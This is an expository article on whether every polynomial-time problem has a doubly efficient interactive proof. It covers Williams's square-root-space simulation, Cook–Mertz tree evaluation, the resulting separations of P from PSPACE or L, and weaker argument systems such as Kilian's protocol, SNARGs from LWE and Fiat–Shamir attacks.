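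Each count needs only a few numbers of about v digits, which the algorithm can erase afterwards. A weighted average doesn't magnify errors either, so the same rounding works. The total is still about v log v cells.

Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion to public coins would be less suitable here because it slows the verifier by a polynomial factor, which could raise a near-linear bound to quadratic or worse.

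### The honest prover plays no part

The search considers every reply that any prover could make, so the space bound doesn't depend on the honest prover's running time. If a problem in P needed more than near-linear memory, it couldn't have a near-linear-time verifier, even if the honest prover had unlimited time. The search also finds the best reply at each step, so an optimal prover needs an amount of memory not much larger than the verifier's running time, although it may need exponential time.

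Statistical soundness, however, is essential. In an argument, a prover with unlimited computing power may be able to defend false claims. The value of the tree can then be close to 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the search cannot use it to distinguish the two cases.

By the same calculation, a verifier that takes n^c steps, for some fixed c, can check only problems solvable with about n^c·log n memory cells. If a single c worked for every problem in P, P would therefore differ from PSPACE.

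### How much memory a long computation needs

The limit excludes a problem only if every algorithm for it needs a lot of memory, and a long running time does not imply that. An algorithm that takes t steps can use at most about t memory cells, but another algorithm may solve the same problem with far fewer.

The general results on this question concern multitape Turing machines, which keep their data on a fixed number of tapes. Each tape has one reading head, which moves at most one cell per step. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed in 1975 that any computation taking t steps on such a machine can be done with at most about t/log t memory cells. This was the best known bound until *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) reduced it to about √(t log t). For a computation of 10^12 steps, the old bound is about 25 billion cells and the new one about 6 million, ignoring constant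 factors.

Before this theorem, the memory limit looked like strong evidence against fast verifiers. According to Williams, many researchers had believed for decades that some t-step computations need more than t^(1−ε) memory cells for every ε > 0. If they had been right, no protocol could have let a verifier check every t-step computation in t^0.99 steps, even with an all-powerful prover.

Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. During one block, the heads can visit only a short stretch of each tape, so the block's result depends on only a few earlier blocks, namely the one just before it and those that last wrote on the stretches it visits. An algorithm can therefore find the result of the final block by recursively computing the blocks it depends on. This recursion forms a tree with about t/b levels, whose nodes each hold a value of about b bits. Many blocks appear in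 the tree repeatedly, and the algorithm recomputes them every time instead of storing them.

An ordinary depth-first search of this tree saves no memory, because it keeps about b bits at each of t/b levels, or t bits in total. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz published an algorithm for Tree Evaluation, the problem of computing the value at the root of such a tree, that needs only about b + (t/b)·log b bits. With b close to √(t log t), both terms are about √(t log t).

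Their algorithm does part of its work in memory that already holds other data. In a simple case, a program needs the product of two values x and y lower in the tree, but the only two cells available contain 5 and 7, which another part of the program still needs. The program can add x to the first cell and y to the second, and subtract them again later. It can then use the identity

(5+x)(7+y) − (5+x)·7 − 5·(7+y) + 5·7 = xy.

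For x = 2 and y = 3, this is 70 − 49 − 50 + 35 = 6. The program has to compute x and y more than once, but it needs no separate cells for them, and the two cells hold 5 and 7 again at the end. Cook and Mertz extend the idea to arbitrary functions by writing them as polynomials. Each level of the tree then adds only about log b bits of bookkeeping.

### From quadratic to cubic time

For t = n², Williams's bound is n·√(2 log n), which is already near-linear in the strict sense. Every problem that a multitape machine can solve in n² steps therefore satisfies the memory limit, whether or not it has a doubly efficient proof. The limit is thus no evidence against near-linear verifiers for quadratic-time computations.

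For t = n³, the bound is about n^1.5 · √(3 log n). If every problem solvable in n³ steps had a near-linear verifier, searching through all conversations would solve each of them in near-linear memory, improving on Williams's theorem. For an input of a million bits, the theorem gives a bound of about 8 billion cells. A verifier that takes n log n steps would reduce this to about half a billion, again ignoring constant factors. The difference grows with the exponent. For t = n^10, the theorem gives about n^5 cells, while a near-linear verifier would still give about n.

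More generally, a protocol for all t-step computations gives a better simulation whenever its verifier takes much less than √t steps. Finding such a protocol is therefore at least as hard as finding a better simulation, but that is no reason to think none exists, because no known lower bound rules out a much better simulation. Nobody has even proved that any problem in P needs more than logarithmic space, so the memory limit cannot currently exclude any problem in P.

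All these figures depend on the type of machine. Williams's theorem also covers random-access machines whose pattern of memory accesses is easy to compute in advance, but not arbitrary ones, because a single block may then depend on so many earlier blocks that just recording the dependencies takes too much memory. *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (Williams, 2026), a talk abstract, announces generalizations beyond multitape machines from forthcoming joint work with Danil Sibgatullin.

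The theorem also doesn't cover computations that toss coins. When the algorithm recomputes a block, it has to reuse the same coin tosses, and storing them can take t cells. In November 2026, Ben Daniel's *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* lowered the memory bound for such computations from t to t/√log t. For randomized algorithms that take n² steps, the best known bound is therefore still almost n², and near-linear verifiers for all of them would already give a large improvement.

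Ben Daniel's method counts exactly how many sequences of coin tosses lead to acceptance. Doing this in t^(1−ε) cells would refute the Weak Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is related to the hypothesis that was disproved in October 2026. A bound of t^(1−ε) would therefore probably require a method that uses the fact that these algorithms rarely err.

### Attempts to improve the simulation

Williams's bound was still the best known for deterministic multitape machines in November 2026, according to *Pushdown Reachability Requires N^2 Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Ben Daniel and Majumdar, 2026). A preprint by Nye, *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression* (2025), had claimed to remove the logarithm. Nye withdrew it in January 2026 after acknowledging an error in the method for reducing the tree's height, according to *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, an entry in an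 online list of open problems.

Better algorithms for Tree Evaluation could remove the logarithm, but not every improvement applies to Williams's theorem. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) credits Stoeckl with a version of the Cook–Mertz algorithm that saves a further factor of log log log n. Goldreich explains in the note *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space* that this version doesn't help with the theorem, where the values at the nodes are much longer than the tree is high. Removing the logarithm would make little difference to verifiers anyway, because a bound of √t is still n^1.5 for cubic time. Only a smaller exponent would extend the range of running times for which the memory limit is automatically satisfied.

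AI has found a smaller exponent for a weaker type of machine, one with a single tape. "One-tape time simulation in two-fifths-power space", in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lowers the bound for these machines from √t, known since 1968, to one with exponent 2/5. This does not improve the bound for several tapes. Moving a computation of t steps from several tapes to one can take about t² steps, because the single head has to travel back and forth. The two-fifths power of t² is t^0.8, which is much more than √t.

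### One fast algorithm and one small one

Goldreich's theorem includes both the memory limit and the earlier observation that a polynomial-time algorithm with coin tosses must solve the problem, which puts the problem in the class BPP. A problem with a doubly efficient proof therefore has a fast algorithm and a small-memory algorithm, but these may be different algorithms. The honest prover may use a lot of memory, and the search through all conversations takes exponential time.

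Tree Evaluation shows how different the two requirements, polynomial time and small memory, can be. The obvious algorithm runs in polynomial time. The Cook–Mertz algorithm uses much less memory, about log n·log log n bits, but takes more than polynomial time. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, April 2026) gives algorithms that run in polynomial time and need about (log n)^(1+ε) bits, for any ε > 0. Nobody knows a general way to combine a fast algorithm and a low-memory algorithm for the same problem into one that is both.

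The protocols for small memory need one algorithm that meets both bounds, because the honest prover has to compute the memory states it sends. So even if researchers improved S² to S in those protocols, the problems with known proofs might still be fewer than the memory limit allows. Goldreich asks for a proof of, or evidence against, either of two conjectures that would narrow this gap:

- Every problem in P that some algorithm, however slow, solves with √n memory cells has a doubly efficient proof.
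- Every problem with a doubly efficient proof has a single randomized algorithm that runs in polynomial time and near-linear space.

### Verifier time for arbitrary computations

For a computation of t steps with no restriction on depth or memory, the general protocols with an efficient prover don't save the verifier any time, because the depth and the memory S may both be about t.

Reducing S first, by applying the protocols to Williams's small-memory algorithm instead of the original computation, does not give a doubly efficient proof. The verifier's S² steps come to t log t, which is more than t. The algorithm can also take about 2^S steps, so the honest prover would need exponential time.

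An all-powerful prover could handle that, but the verifier still wouldn't save time. Repeatedly squaring the table of memory states covers a computation of 2^S steps in about S squarings. Each squaring takes the verifier at least about S steps, because naming a memory state takes S bits. With S near √(t log t), the total is again at least about t log t. So with either kind of prover, these methods are no faster for the verifier than running the computation.

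This leaves a wide gap between what the protocols achieve and what the memory limit rules out, even if Williams's bound is the best possible. A verifier that takes about √t steps would be consistent with everything known about time and memory.

Majumdar's paper suggests looking for such a verifier for a single problem, pushdown reachability. A pushdown system is a standard model of programs whose functions call one another. It has a fixed set of control states and a stack, on which it can add or remove only the top item. The problem is to decide whether such a system can get from one given state to another, starting and ending with an empty stack. Standard algorithms take about N³ steps for a system of size N, and Majumdar proves that no deterministic multitape machine can solve the problem in N^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0. Nobody has proved such a bound for 3SUM or t-clique.

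The proof encodes a T-step computation as a pushdown system of size about T^(1/2+o(1)), if the input is short compared with T. If pushdown reachability had a near-linear verifier that could construct the system in little more time than it takes to write it down, the verifier could check any such computation in not much more than √T steps. This would not imply a simulation using less memory than Williams's, so the memory limit gives no reason to think such a verifier impossible.

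## What a yes and what a no would each prove

The memory limit cannot yet exclude any problem in P, but because of it, an answer to the open question would also settle other famous ones. If every problem in P has a doubly efficient interactive proof, then P differs from PSPACE. If some problem in P has none, then P differs from both L and NC. All three separations were open in early December 2026.

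### If the answer is yes

If the answer is yes, every problem in P can be solved with near-linear memory. PSPACE contains problems that need more, by the space hierarchy theorem of 1965, so P and PSPACE would be different. In the version of the theorem Williams uses, an algorithm with s memory cells can solve some problem that no algorithm with s′ cells can, if s′ is at least n and s′/s tends to zero.

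The proof constructs a program D such that, for every program that uses too little memory, D gives a different answer on some input. D's input is the description of a program M followed by any number of zeros, n bits in all. D runs M on this same input, using at most n² cells of memory for the run, and gives the opposite answer. If M runs out of room, or runs for so long that it must be in a loop, D answers no. Suppose that some M solved the same problem as D with only n^1.5 cells. With enough zeros after M's description, the run would fit into the n² cells, so D would give the opposite of M's answer, a contradiction. The problem that D solves is therefore in PSPACE but needs more than near-linear memory. If every polynomial-time computation has a doubly efficient interactive proof, this problem lies outside P.

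This conclusion holds for any verifier exponent c, even 100, as long as c is the same for every problem in P. The memory limit is then about n^c·log n cells, and a version of D with n^(c+1) cells solves a problem that no machine within that limit can solve. If each problem may have its own exponent, there is no contradiction, because each problem in PSPACE has its own exponent too.

The converse also holds if the honest prover doesn't have to be efficient. Suppose n^a memory cells were enough for every problem in P. Repeatedly squaring the table of memory states would then give every problem in P a verifier that takes about n^(2a) steps. So with an unbounded prover, a fixed exponent for the verifier's time is equivalent to a fixed exponent for memory.

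Wehar (2025), in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, studies a problem that shows how far a yes would go beyond what is known. The problem can be pictured as several combination locks wired to the same buttons. Each lock has a limited number of states and changes state at every press. The task is to decide whether any sequence of presses leaves all the locks open. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P equals PSPACE.

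Wehar had shown earlier that the lock problem needs almost n memory cells. By Williams's theorem, an algorithm much faster than n² steps could be converted into one that uses less memory than Wehar's bound allows, so the problem needs nearly n² steps on a multitape machine. Before 2025, according to Williams, the best lower bound proved for any problem solvable in linear memory was about n log n steps, except on one-tape machines. A yes would prove a stronger bound for the lock problem, showing that it needs more than n^k steps for every k.

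Suppose that, for some fixed number of locks and some β ≥ 1 and ε > 0, one could translate every computation of n^(β+ε) steps into an instance of the lock problem in only n^β steps. Wehar also shows that n^β memory cells would then be enough for every problem in P. The assumption is very strong, because it would also make PSPACE equal to EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in 2^(n^k) steps for some k.

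### Exponential time in little memory

A yes would also limit the memory needed for problems far outside P. Every problem solvable in 2^(an) steps, for any constant a, would need at most 2^(δn) memory cells for every δ > 0. The proof uses padding, which lengthens the input so that the same running time is smaller relative to the input's length.

1. Take a problem A that some algorithm solves in 2^(an) steps, and fix δ. Add a marker and zeros to each input x until its length is N = 2^(δn/2).
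2. To solve the padded problem, a program can remove the zeros and run the algorithm for A. This takes about 2^(an) steps, which is N^(2a/δ). Since a and δ are constants, this is a fixed power of N, and the padded problem is in P.
3. On a yes, some algorithm solves the padded problem in near-linear memory, which is less than N² cells for large N. And N² is 2^(δn).
4. To solve A on input x, write out the padding and run that algorithm. The padding takes only N cells, so the total is still below 2^(δn).

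If the verifier's exponent is a fixed c instead, padding to length 2^(δn/(c+2)) gives the same result.

For a computation of 2^n steps with n = 200, Williams's theorem gives a bound of about 10^31 memory cells, ignoring constant factors. With δ = 0.1, a yes would lower that bound to about a million. The running time could still be astronomical, because the argument provides no fast algorithm.

### If the answer is no

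Suppose instead that some problem in P has no doubly efficient proof. The protocol for shallow circuits covers all of log-space uniform NC, which contains L, so this problem lies outside both classes. Hence P ≠ NC and P ≠ L. This holds for both meanings of "near-linear", because the protocol meets the strict standard. The problem would also lie outside BPL, the version of L in which algorithms may toss coins, because L and BPL are equal. OpenAI's model proved this equality in 2026, and Fortnow (2026) lists the result in *Open No More*.

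The known protocols imply more than these two separations. The problem can't have log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size and depth about n, because those would give it a near-linear verifier. Likewise, every polynomial-time algorithm for it must use more than n^0.499 memory cells. Nobody can prove lower bounds close to these for any problem in P today. As far as anyone knows, every problem in P might have circuits of depth proportional to log n.

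A no to the more modest question would prove even more. For every c, some problem in P would have no doubly efficient interactive proof with a verifier that runs in time n^c. Uniform circuits of polynomial size for that problem would need depth about n^c, and polynomial-time algorithms for it would need almost n^(c/2) memory cells.

### One separation or the other

If P = L, the answer is yes, because the known protocols cover L. If P = PSPACE, the answer is no, because P then contains problems that need n² cells of memory, and that requirement rules out a near-linear verifier. The honest prover could still run in polynomial time, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute a prover's best strategy, and if P = PSPACE, a polynomial-time algorithm can too.

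The space hierarchy theorem shows that L ≠ PSPACE, so P must differ from at least one of them, but nobody knows which. Proving either answer, yes or no, would identify one of the two that differs from P.

| Near-linear verifier for all of P | n^c verifier for all of P, with a single c | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | P ≠ PSPACE |
| no | yes | P ≠ PSPACE, P ≠ L and P ≠ NC |
| no | no | P ≠ L and P ≠ NC |

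The middle row would prove the most, because it combines a protocol with an impossibility result.

P = L would be enough for a yes and P = PSPACE for a no, but most complexity theorists expect both equations to be false, in which case neither settles the question. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson calls P ≠ PSPACE "an extremely secure conjecture" by the standards of the field. Confidence in it should be at least as high as confidence in P ≠ NP, since PSPACE contains NP, and Aaronson puts P ≠ NP at 96 per cent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). But P ≠ PSPACE is necessary for a yes, not sufficient. P could differ from PSPACE and still contain, for every k, a problem that needs at least n^k memory cells, and then no fixed exponent would bound the verifier's running time for all problems in P. A proof of P ≠ NP would imply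 P ≠ PSPACE but leave the question open.

### Who expects long computations to need memory

The more relevant belief is that some efficient computations need a lot of memory. In 1986, Michael Sipser hypothesized, roughly, that some problems solvable in 2^n steps on a multitape machine need more than 2^(0.99n) memory cells, as Fortnow recounts in BLOG@CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*. Sipser used this hypothesis to show that RP = P, where RP is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms with coin tosses solve without ever wrongly answering yes. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson later used a similar assumption to remove coin tosses from a wider class of algorithms, though the resulting algorithms were slower.

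The padding argument shows that a yes would contradict Sipser's hypothesis, as would a single exponent for all verifiers. For almost forty years, a plausible assumption therefore implied that the answer to both questions was no.

Williams's theorem refuted the hypothesis, since any computation of 2^n steps can be done with about 2^(n/2) cells. But a much weaker assumption is enough for the conclusion about verifiers. If some problem solvable in 2^n steps needs more than 2^(0.01n) cells, padding still shows that no fixed exponent is enough for the verifier. For near-linear verifiers, the argument also works without padding. If some problems solvable in t = n³ steps need t^0.49 cells, they need n^1.47 cells, which is too many for a problem with a near-linear verifier.

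The weaker hypotheses are consistent with everything known, but they have less behind them than Sipser's once had. Researchers who want to remove coin tosses no longer need to assume anything about memory. Williams points out that Nisan and Wigderson's result can rest on a weaker assumption about algorithms that guess, which the new theorem almost certainly cannot touch. (The ultimate goal, P = BPP, is still unproved. It was among the problems missing from OpenAI's October results, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*.)

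There is also little evidence that √t is close to the true limit. Williams asks whether one could apply the simulation repeatedly to its own blocks until t steps needed only t^ε cells for every ε > 0. That would put all of P in linear memory and prove P ≠ PSPACE. The obstacle is that the Cook–Mertz algorithm must not only run each block but also evaluate a polynomial that extends the block's function to other numbers, and the known way of doing so takes time exponential in the length of the block. Another way to evaluate the polynomial could remove this obstacle.

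### Expectations that failed

The old belief about memory had seemed well founded because of limits that theorists had proved for a pebble game. In this game, each pebble on a network stands for a stored value, and a player may compute a new value only when all the values it depends on have pebbles. No player can do much better than t/log t pebbles. But the Cook–Mertz algorithm adds new values to cells that are already in use, which the game does not allow, so those limits do not apply to it.

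Tree Evaluation is another example. Stephen Cook and four colleagues proposed using it to separate P from L, and conjectured that even an algorithm that can guess could not solve it in logarithmic memory. Williams reports that the newer algorithms have made many researchers doubt this conjecture. Asadi and Cleve have since found a polynomial-time algorithm that uses close to logarithmic memory.

Williams also describes how the breakthrough could easily have been missed. Theorists linked simulating time to Tree Evaluation only after the Cook–Mertz algorithm had been found. If they had found the link first, they would have known that a good algorithm for Tree Evaluation would improve a simulation that no one had improved in fifty years. They would probably have called this a barrier and stopped looking for the algorithm. Expecting a no just because a yes implies P ≠ PSPACE would be a similar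 mistake, since P ≠ PSPACE is probably true even though it is hard to prove.

The refutations of the 3SUM conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 are further reasons for caution. So is the proof of Richard Lipton's conjecture that, for every ε > 0, a deterministic machine can simulate t steps of a nondeterministic machine in 2^(εt) steps. The conjecture is false if both machines can query a random black box, which was some evidence against it. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) nevertheless proves it, with a much stronger bound than Lipton proposed.

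Gasarch, writing on Computational Complexity, gave two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP: the many failed attempts on SAT and, more convincing to him, the Cook–Levin theorem. The same two kinds of evidence supported the old belief about memory, which turned out to be wrong. Fifty years of work had hardly improved the simulation, and a low-memory algorithm for one problem, running an arbitrary program for t steps, would give one for every t-step computation.

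One of the surprises was an impossibility result rather than a faster or smaller algorithm. On November 23, 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. Most theorists had expected it to be true. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and he raised it by a point after the new proof. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could now come at any time. Fortnow, however, wrote on the blog Computational Complexity on December 3 that he does not expect to see one in his lifetime, by human or machine, because there are no good approaches.

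A no is still the more natural guess for near-linear verifiers. It would follow if even one problem in P needs noticeably more than linear memory, whereas a yes requires both a small-memory algorithm for every problem in P and a protocol. But the guess rests mostly on nobody having found a better simulation, and that kind of evidence recently failed in a closely related case.

### One algorithm or two

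The known protocols require a single algorithm that both runs fast and uses little memory, so memory is only part of the question. The two conjectures that make up Problem 1.5 of Goldreich's survey are about this requirement.

A fast algorithm can need far more memory than a slow one, as with finding a route through a network of one-way streets. In a network of a million junctions, marking every junction reachable from the start takes a few million steps and about a million memory cells. Walter Savitch's method from 1970 needs far less memory. To check for a route of at most 1,024 streets, it tries every junction as a midpoint and checks for two routes of at most 512 streets, one to the midpoint and one from it, using the same memory for each check in turn. A million junctions require only twenty levels of halving, and each level stores a few junction names, so a couple of thousand cells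 are enough. But the method may take about 10^120 steps. In 1992, Barnes, Buss, Ruzzo and Schieber found a polynomial-time algorithm that uses less memory than marking every junction, but the factor it saves grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of junctions.

A verifier can solve this problem without a prover's help, so the problem does not test the conjectures. But it shows why TISP(T,S), which requires a single algorithm to run in both time T and space S, may be much smaller than the class of problems that one algorithm solves in time T and a possibly different one solves in space S.

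Goldreich's first conjecture is that a problem has a doubly efficient proof if it has both a fast algorithm and one that uses √n cells. If all of P has such proofs, the conjecture is automatically true, so a counterexample would also answer the main question with a no. The obstacle would be the honest prover's running time. The verifier can already be fast, since with an all-powerful prover the squaring method needs only about S² steps for an algorithm that uses S cells, which is n when S is √n. The honest prover can find the answer quickly with the fast algorithm, but the protocol requires it to answer questions about the states of the slow one, which may run for 2^√n steps. In effect, the conjecture is that a prover who can solve such a problem quickly can also prove the answer quickly.

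The second conjecture, in the other direction, says that every problem with a doubly efficient proof has a single randomized algorithm that uses both polynomial time and near-linear memory. Shallow circuits are good candidates for a counterexample, since all problems in log-space uniform NC have doubly efficient proofs. Consider a circuit with n^5 gates and depth log² n. Evaluating it layer by layer takes polynomial time, but a single layer may have far more than n gates to store. Working back from the output one path at a time takes very little memory, but may visit gates 2^(log² n) times, which is again about 10^120 for n = 10^6. If the second conjecture is true, every such circuit family has some method that stays within both the time and memory limits. To refute it, one would have to prove that one of these families has no such method.

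If every polynomial-time computation has a doubly efficient interactive proof, the second conjecture would imply that every polynomial-time algorithm has a version that needs only near-linear memory and is at most polynomially slower. Williams lists a far weaker trade-off as an open problem, in which simulating t steps may take time exponential in t^ε and use t^(1−ε) memory cells. Goldreich also thinks it possible that neither description is right and that the problems with doubly efficient proofs lie somewhere between the two classes.

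## Weaker guarantees that cover all of P

Several weaker kinds of proof cover all of P with a fast verifier and a polynomial-time honest prover. In some, the verifier reads random parts of a long written proof or questions provers who cannot communicate with each other. Others protect the verifier only against provers with limited computing power, or add a second prover who argues the opposite side. All of them are limited to problems in BPP, because one can decide the problem by simulating the honest parties. But most avoid the memory limit, because searching through all conversations no longer gives the right answer or no longer fits in a small memory.

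### A long proof that stays fixed

When the parties apply the sum-check protocol to the record of an n^k-step computation, a dishonest prover can invent the final values, because the verifier cannot compute them. The prover cannot do this if it has to write out the polynomial encoding of the whole record as a table of values before the verifier tosses any coins, and nobody can change the table afterwards. The verifier then looks up the values it needs. It also reads the table along a few random lines to check that it is close to the encoding of some record, and checks that this record begins with the right input. If any step in the record is wrong, the sum-check protocol detects the error with high probability.

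In an interactive oracle proof, the prover writes long strings over several rounds, and the verifier reads only a few symbols of each. The prover can also write everything at once, including its replies to every possible sequence of challenges, which gives a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP). With a suitable encoding, the PCP's length is still polynomial.

*Linear Prover IOPs in Log Star Rounds* (Athamnah, Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, 2025) gives an interactive version for circuits with S gates and a regular wiring pattern, in which the prover needs a circuit of size proportional to S. After some preprocessing, the verifier runs in time polylogarithmic in S. The number of rounds is a constant plus log\* S, the number of times one must take the logarithm of S before the result is at most 1. For any S up to 2^65536, log\* S is at most 5. Regular circuits include those that apply one small circuit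 repeatedly, so the result covers iterated hashing, for which no proof is known with a single, unrestricted prover and a verifier that runs in near-linear time.

A small example shows why the memory limit doesn't apply. Suppose a proof has three bits, and the verifier picks two of them at random and accepts if they differ. At least two of the three bits must be equal, so every written proof fails on at least one of the three pairs, and the best possible chance of acceptance is 2/3. A prover who answers by message sees which pair the verifier wants and can reply 0 and 1 every time. The search through all conversations picks the best reply on each branch separately, so it would compute a value of 1 instead of 2/3.

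A correct search would have to try whole strings, keeping each one in memory while going through the verifier's coin tosses. In these constructions the string is at least as long as the record, so the search needs at least n^k cells, which is no better than running the computation.

However, someone other than the verifier must store the string and guarantee that the prover cannot alter it, because just copying the string would take the verifier longer than its time limit.

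### Provers who cannot communicate

Preventing two provers from communicating has much the same effect as fixing the proof. The verifier asks the first prover for all the entries it wants to read, and the second for only one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know which other entries the verifier asked about, so its answers define a fixed string. If the first prover's answers differ from that string in at least one of the q entries, the verifier detects this with probability at least 1/q, and it can repeat the test to make the chance of missing a difference small. Both honest provers compute the same PCP, which takes polynomial time.

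The search fails here because it lets every reply depend on the whole conversation, including the questions to the other prover. In 1990, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that separated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. A single prover can do this only for claims in PSPACE. But the verifier has to be sure that the provers are separated, which they cannot prove through any message they send.

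### Kilian's protocol

In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how a single prover can commit to a long proof without anyone having to store it for the verifier. The protocol uses a hash function whose collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same hash, are hard to find.

1. The verifier chooses a hash function at random from a suitable family and tells the prover which one it is.
2. The prover computes a PCP for its claim. It hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. It sends only the root.
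3. The verifier tosses its coins and sends the positions it wants to read.
4. For each position, the prover sends the entry and the other hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the root. If the root matches, the verifier accepts the entry as genuine and uses it in the PCP's check.

If the PCP has eight entries, the prover opens the third by sending entries 3 and 4, the hash of entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The verifier then computes three hashes to reach the root. For a PCP with 2^40 entries and 32-byte hashes, the prover sends about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, to open one entry. A verifier that reads 100 entries receives about 128 kilobytes and computes about 4,000 hashes.

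The prover would have to find a collision to change an entry after seeing the verifier's questions, which takes about 2^128 attempts by trial and error for a 32-byte hash. But collisions always exist, because there are more possible inputs than hashes, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find enough of them to open the entries however it liked. The best prover's chance of success may therefore be close to 1 even for a false claim. The search would still compute this chance correctly, but the chance would no longer indicate whether the claim is true.

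Kilian designed the protocol for NP. Goldreich points out that it also gives an argument with a near-linear verifier and a polynomial-time honest prover for every problem in BPP, and hence in P. The protocol needs only a constant number of rounds.

### Arguments with one or two messages

A single prover can also replace several separated ones if it cannot read the questions. Private information retrieval is a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which entry. The verifier can use it to hide the questions meant for the separated provers and send them all to one prover, who answers each without knowing what it is. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent every kind of coordination between the answers, so the underlying protocol has to withstand some strategies that separated provers could not carry out. Goldreich reports that this method gives every problem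 in P an argument with only two messages, one in each direction.

In *SNARGs for P from LWE* (2021), Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin removed the verifier's message as well. The parties agree on a public random string in advance. The prover then sends a single message, which anyone can check. For a computation of T steps, the length of the message and the time to check it are polylogarithmic in T, apart from the time to read the input and a factor that depends on the security level. The verifier's time is therefore near-linear in n for every problem in P.

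The method resembles the batching of claims about memory states. After each step, the prover hashes the whole memory down to the root of a hash tree, as in Kilian's protocol. Each step touches only a few cells, so opening a few entries is enough to show that the step leads from one root to the next. The prover then gives one short batch argument that all T steps are correct. Statistically sound batch proofs for all of NP probably don't exist, at least with efficient provers, but Choudhuri and his co-authors construct batch arguments for NP that are computationally sound.

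Their security proof assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. LWE is the problem of finding secret numbers from linear equations that are slightly wrong. For example, suppose two secret numbers x and y satisfy 12x + 30y ≈ 11 and 5x + 61y ≈ 84 modulo 97, with each equation off by at most 1. The solution x = 7, y = 4 gives 10 and 85. Trial and error easily solves a case this small but is hopeless with hundreds of unknowns. The usual method of eliminating one unknown after another also fails, because the errors add up until the solution can no longer be recovered from the equations.

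### Why arguments rest on assumptions

Goldreich proves that if some argument is not also a proof, then PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. In such an argument, a prover with unlimited computing power can convince the verifier of false claims, although no polynomial-size prover can. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each input length may have its own circuit, even if no single program can generate all the circuits. Because P/poly contains P, it would also follow that P ≠ PSPACE.

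An algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the best prover's next message in any conversation. If every problem in PSPACE had polynomial-size circuits, such circuits could compute these messages too. A prover using them would deceive the verifier as often as an unlimited prover does, so the protocol would not even be an argument.

Together with the memory limit, this theorem shows that if all of P has arguments with near-linear verifiers, then P ≠ PSPACE. If all of these arguments are also proofs, the answer to the open question is yes, and the memory limit implies P ≠ PSPACE. If at least one of them is not a proof, Goldreich's theorem implies P ≠ PSPACE. So constructing such arguments without an unproved assumption would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE.

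### Attacks on the shortcut

Many arguments used in practice are non-interactive. Their designers start with an interactive protocol and apply the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the messages so far. They hope that the prover can influence the hash no better than it could influence the verifier's coin tosses. Athamnah and colleagues note that this isn't true in general, and that attacks exist even on some practical protocols.

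The attack they cite appeared in 2025 in *How to Prove False Statements*, by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov. It applies to a popular argument built on the shallow-circuit protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues. An attacker who can choose the circuit builds the hash function into it. The circuit can then compute the challenge in advance, which lets the attacker make a false claim pass the check at that point. A better hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can build that into a circuit too. For any circuit and any desired output, the attacker can construct another circuit that computes the same function, along with a convincing proof of that output, even if the output is wrong.

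The original interactive protocol is not at risk, because the verifier tosses its coins only after the prover has committed, so no circuit can contain the result. Choudhuri, Jain and Jin also use the Fiat–Shamir method, but with special hash functions. They prove that the method is sound for the protocols they apply it to, assuming that LWE is hard.

### The state of the lattice assumptions

LWE is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems that is much faster than earlier ones on very large inputs. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm works only on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Designers like this structure because it makes encryption more efficient. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, encryption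 and signature standards from the US standards institute NIST, use a structured form of LWE. The arguments for P need only the unstructured form.

The most detailed outside review is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers. The algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps on lattices with a fixed number of structured components of size n. Against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is much worse than older attacks. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for the security of the unstructured systems, though one laboratory's failure to find an attack does not prove that none exists.

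Even if somebody extended the algorithm to unstructured lattices, an attack taking n^(log n) steps would be too slow to refute the assumption made by Choudhuri and his co-authors, which rules out only polynomial-time attacks. According to Goldreich, however, the first two-message arguments for all of P needed private information retrieval that can withstand attacks of about this length. Later work reduced the requirement to polynomial-time attacks.

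The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has also led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, as CIRG mentions. These attacks seem to be of theoretical interest only. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the underlying algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

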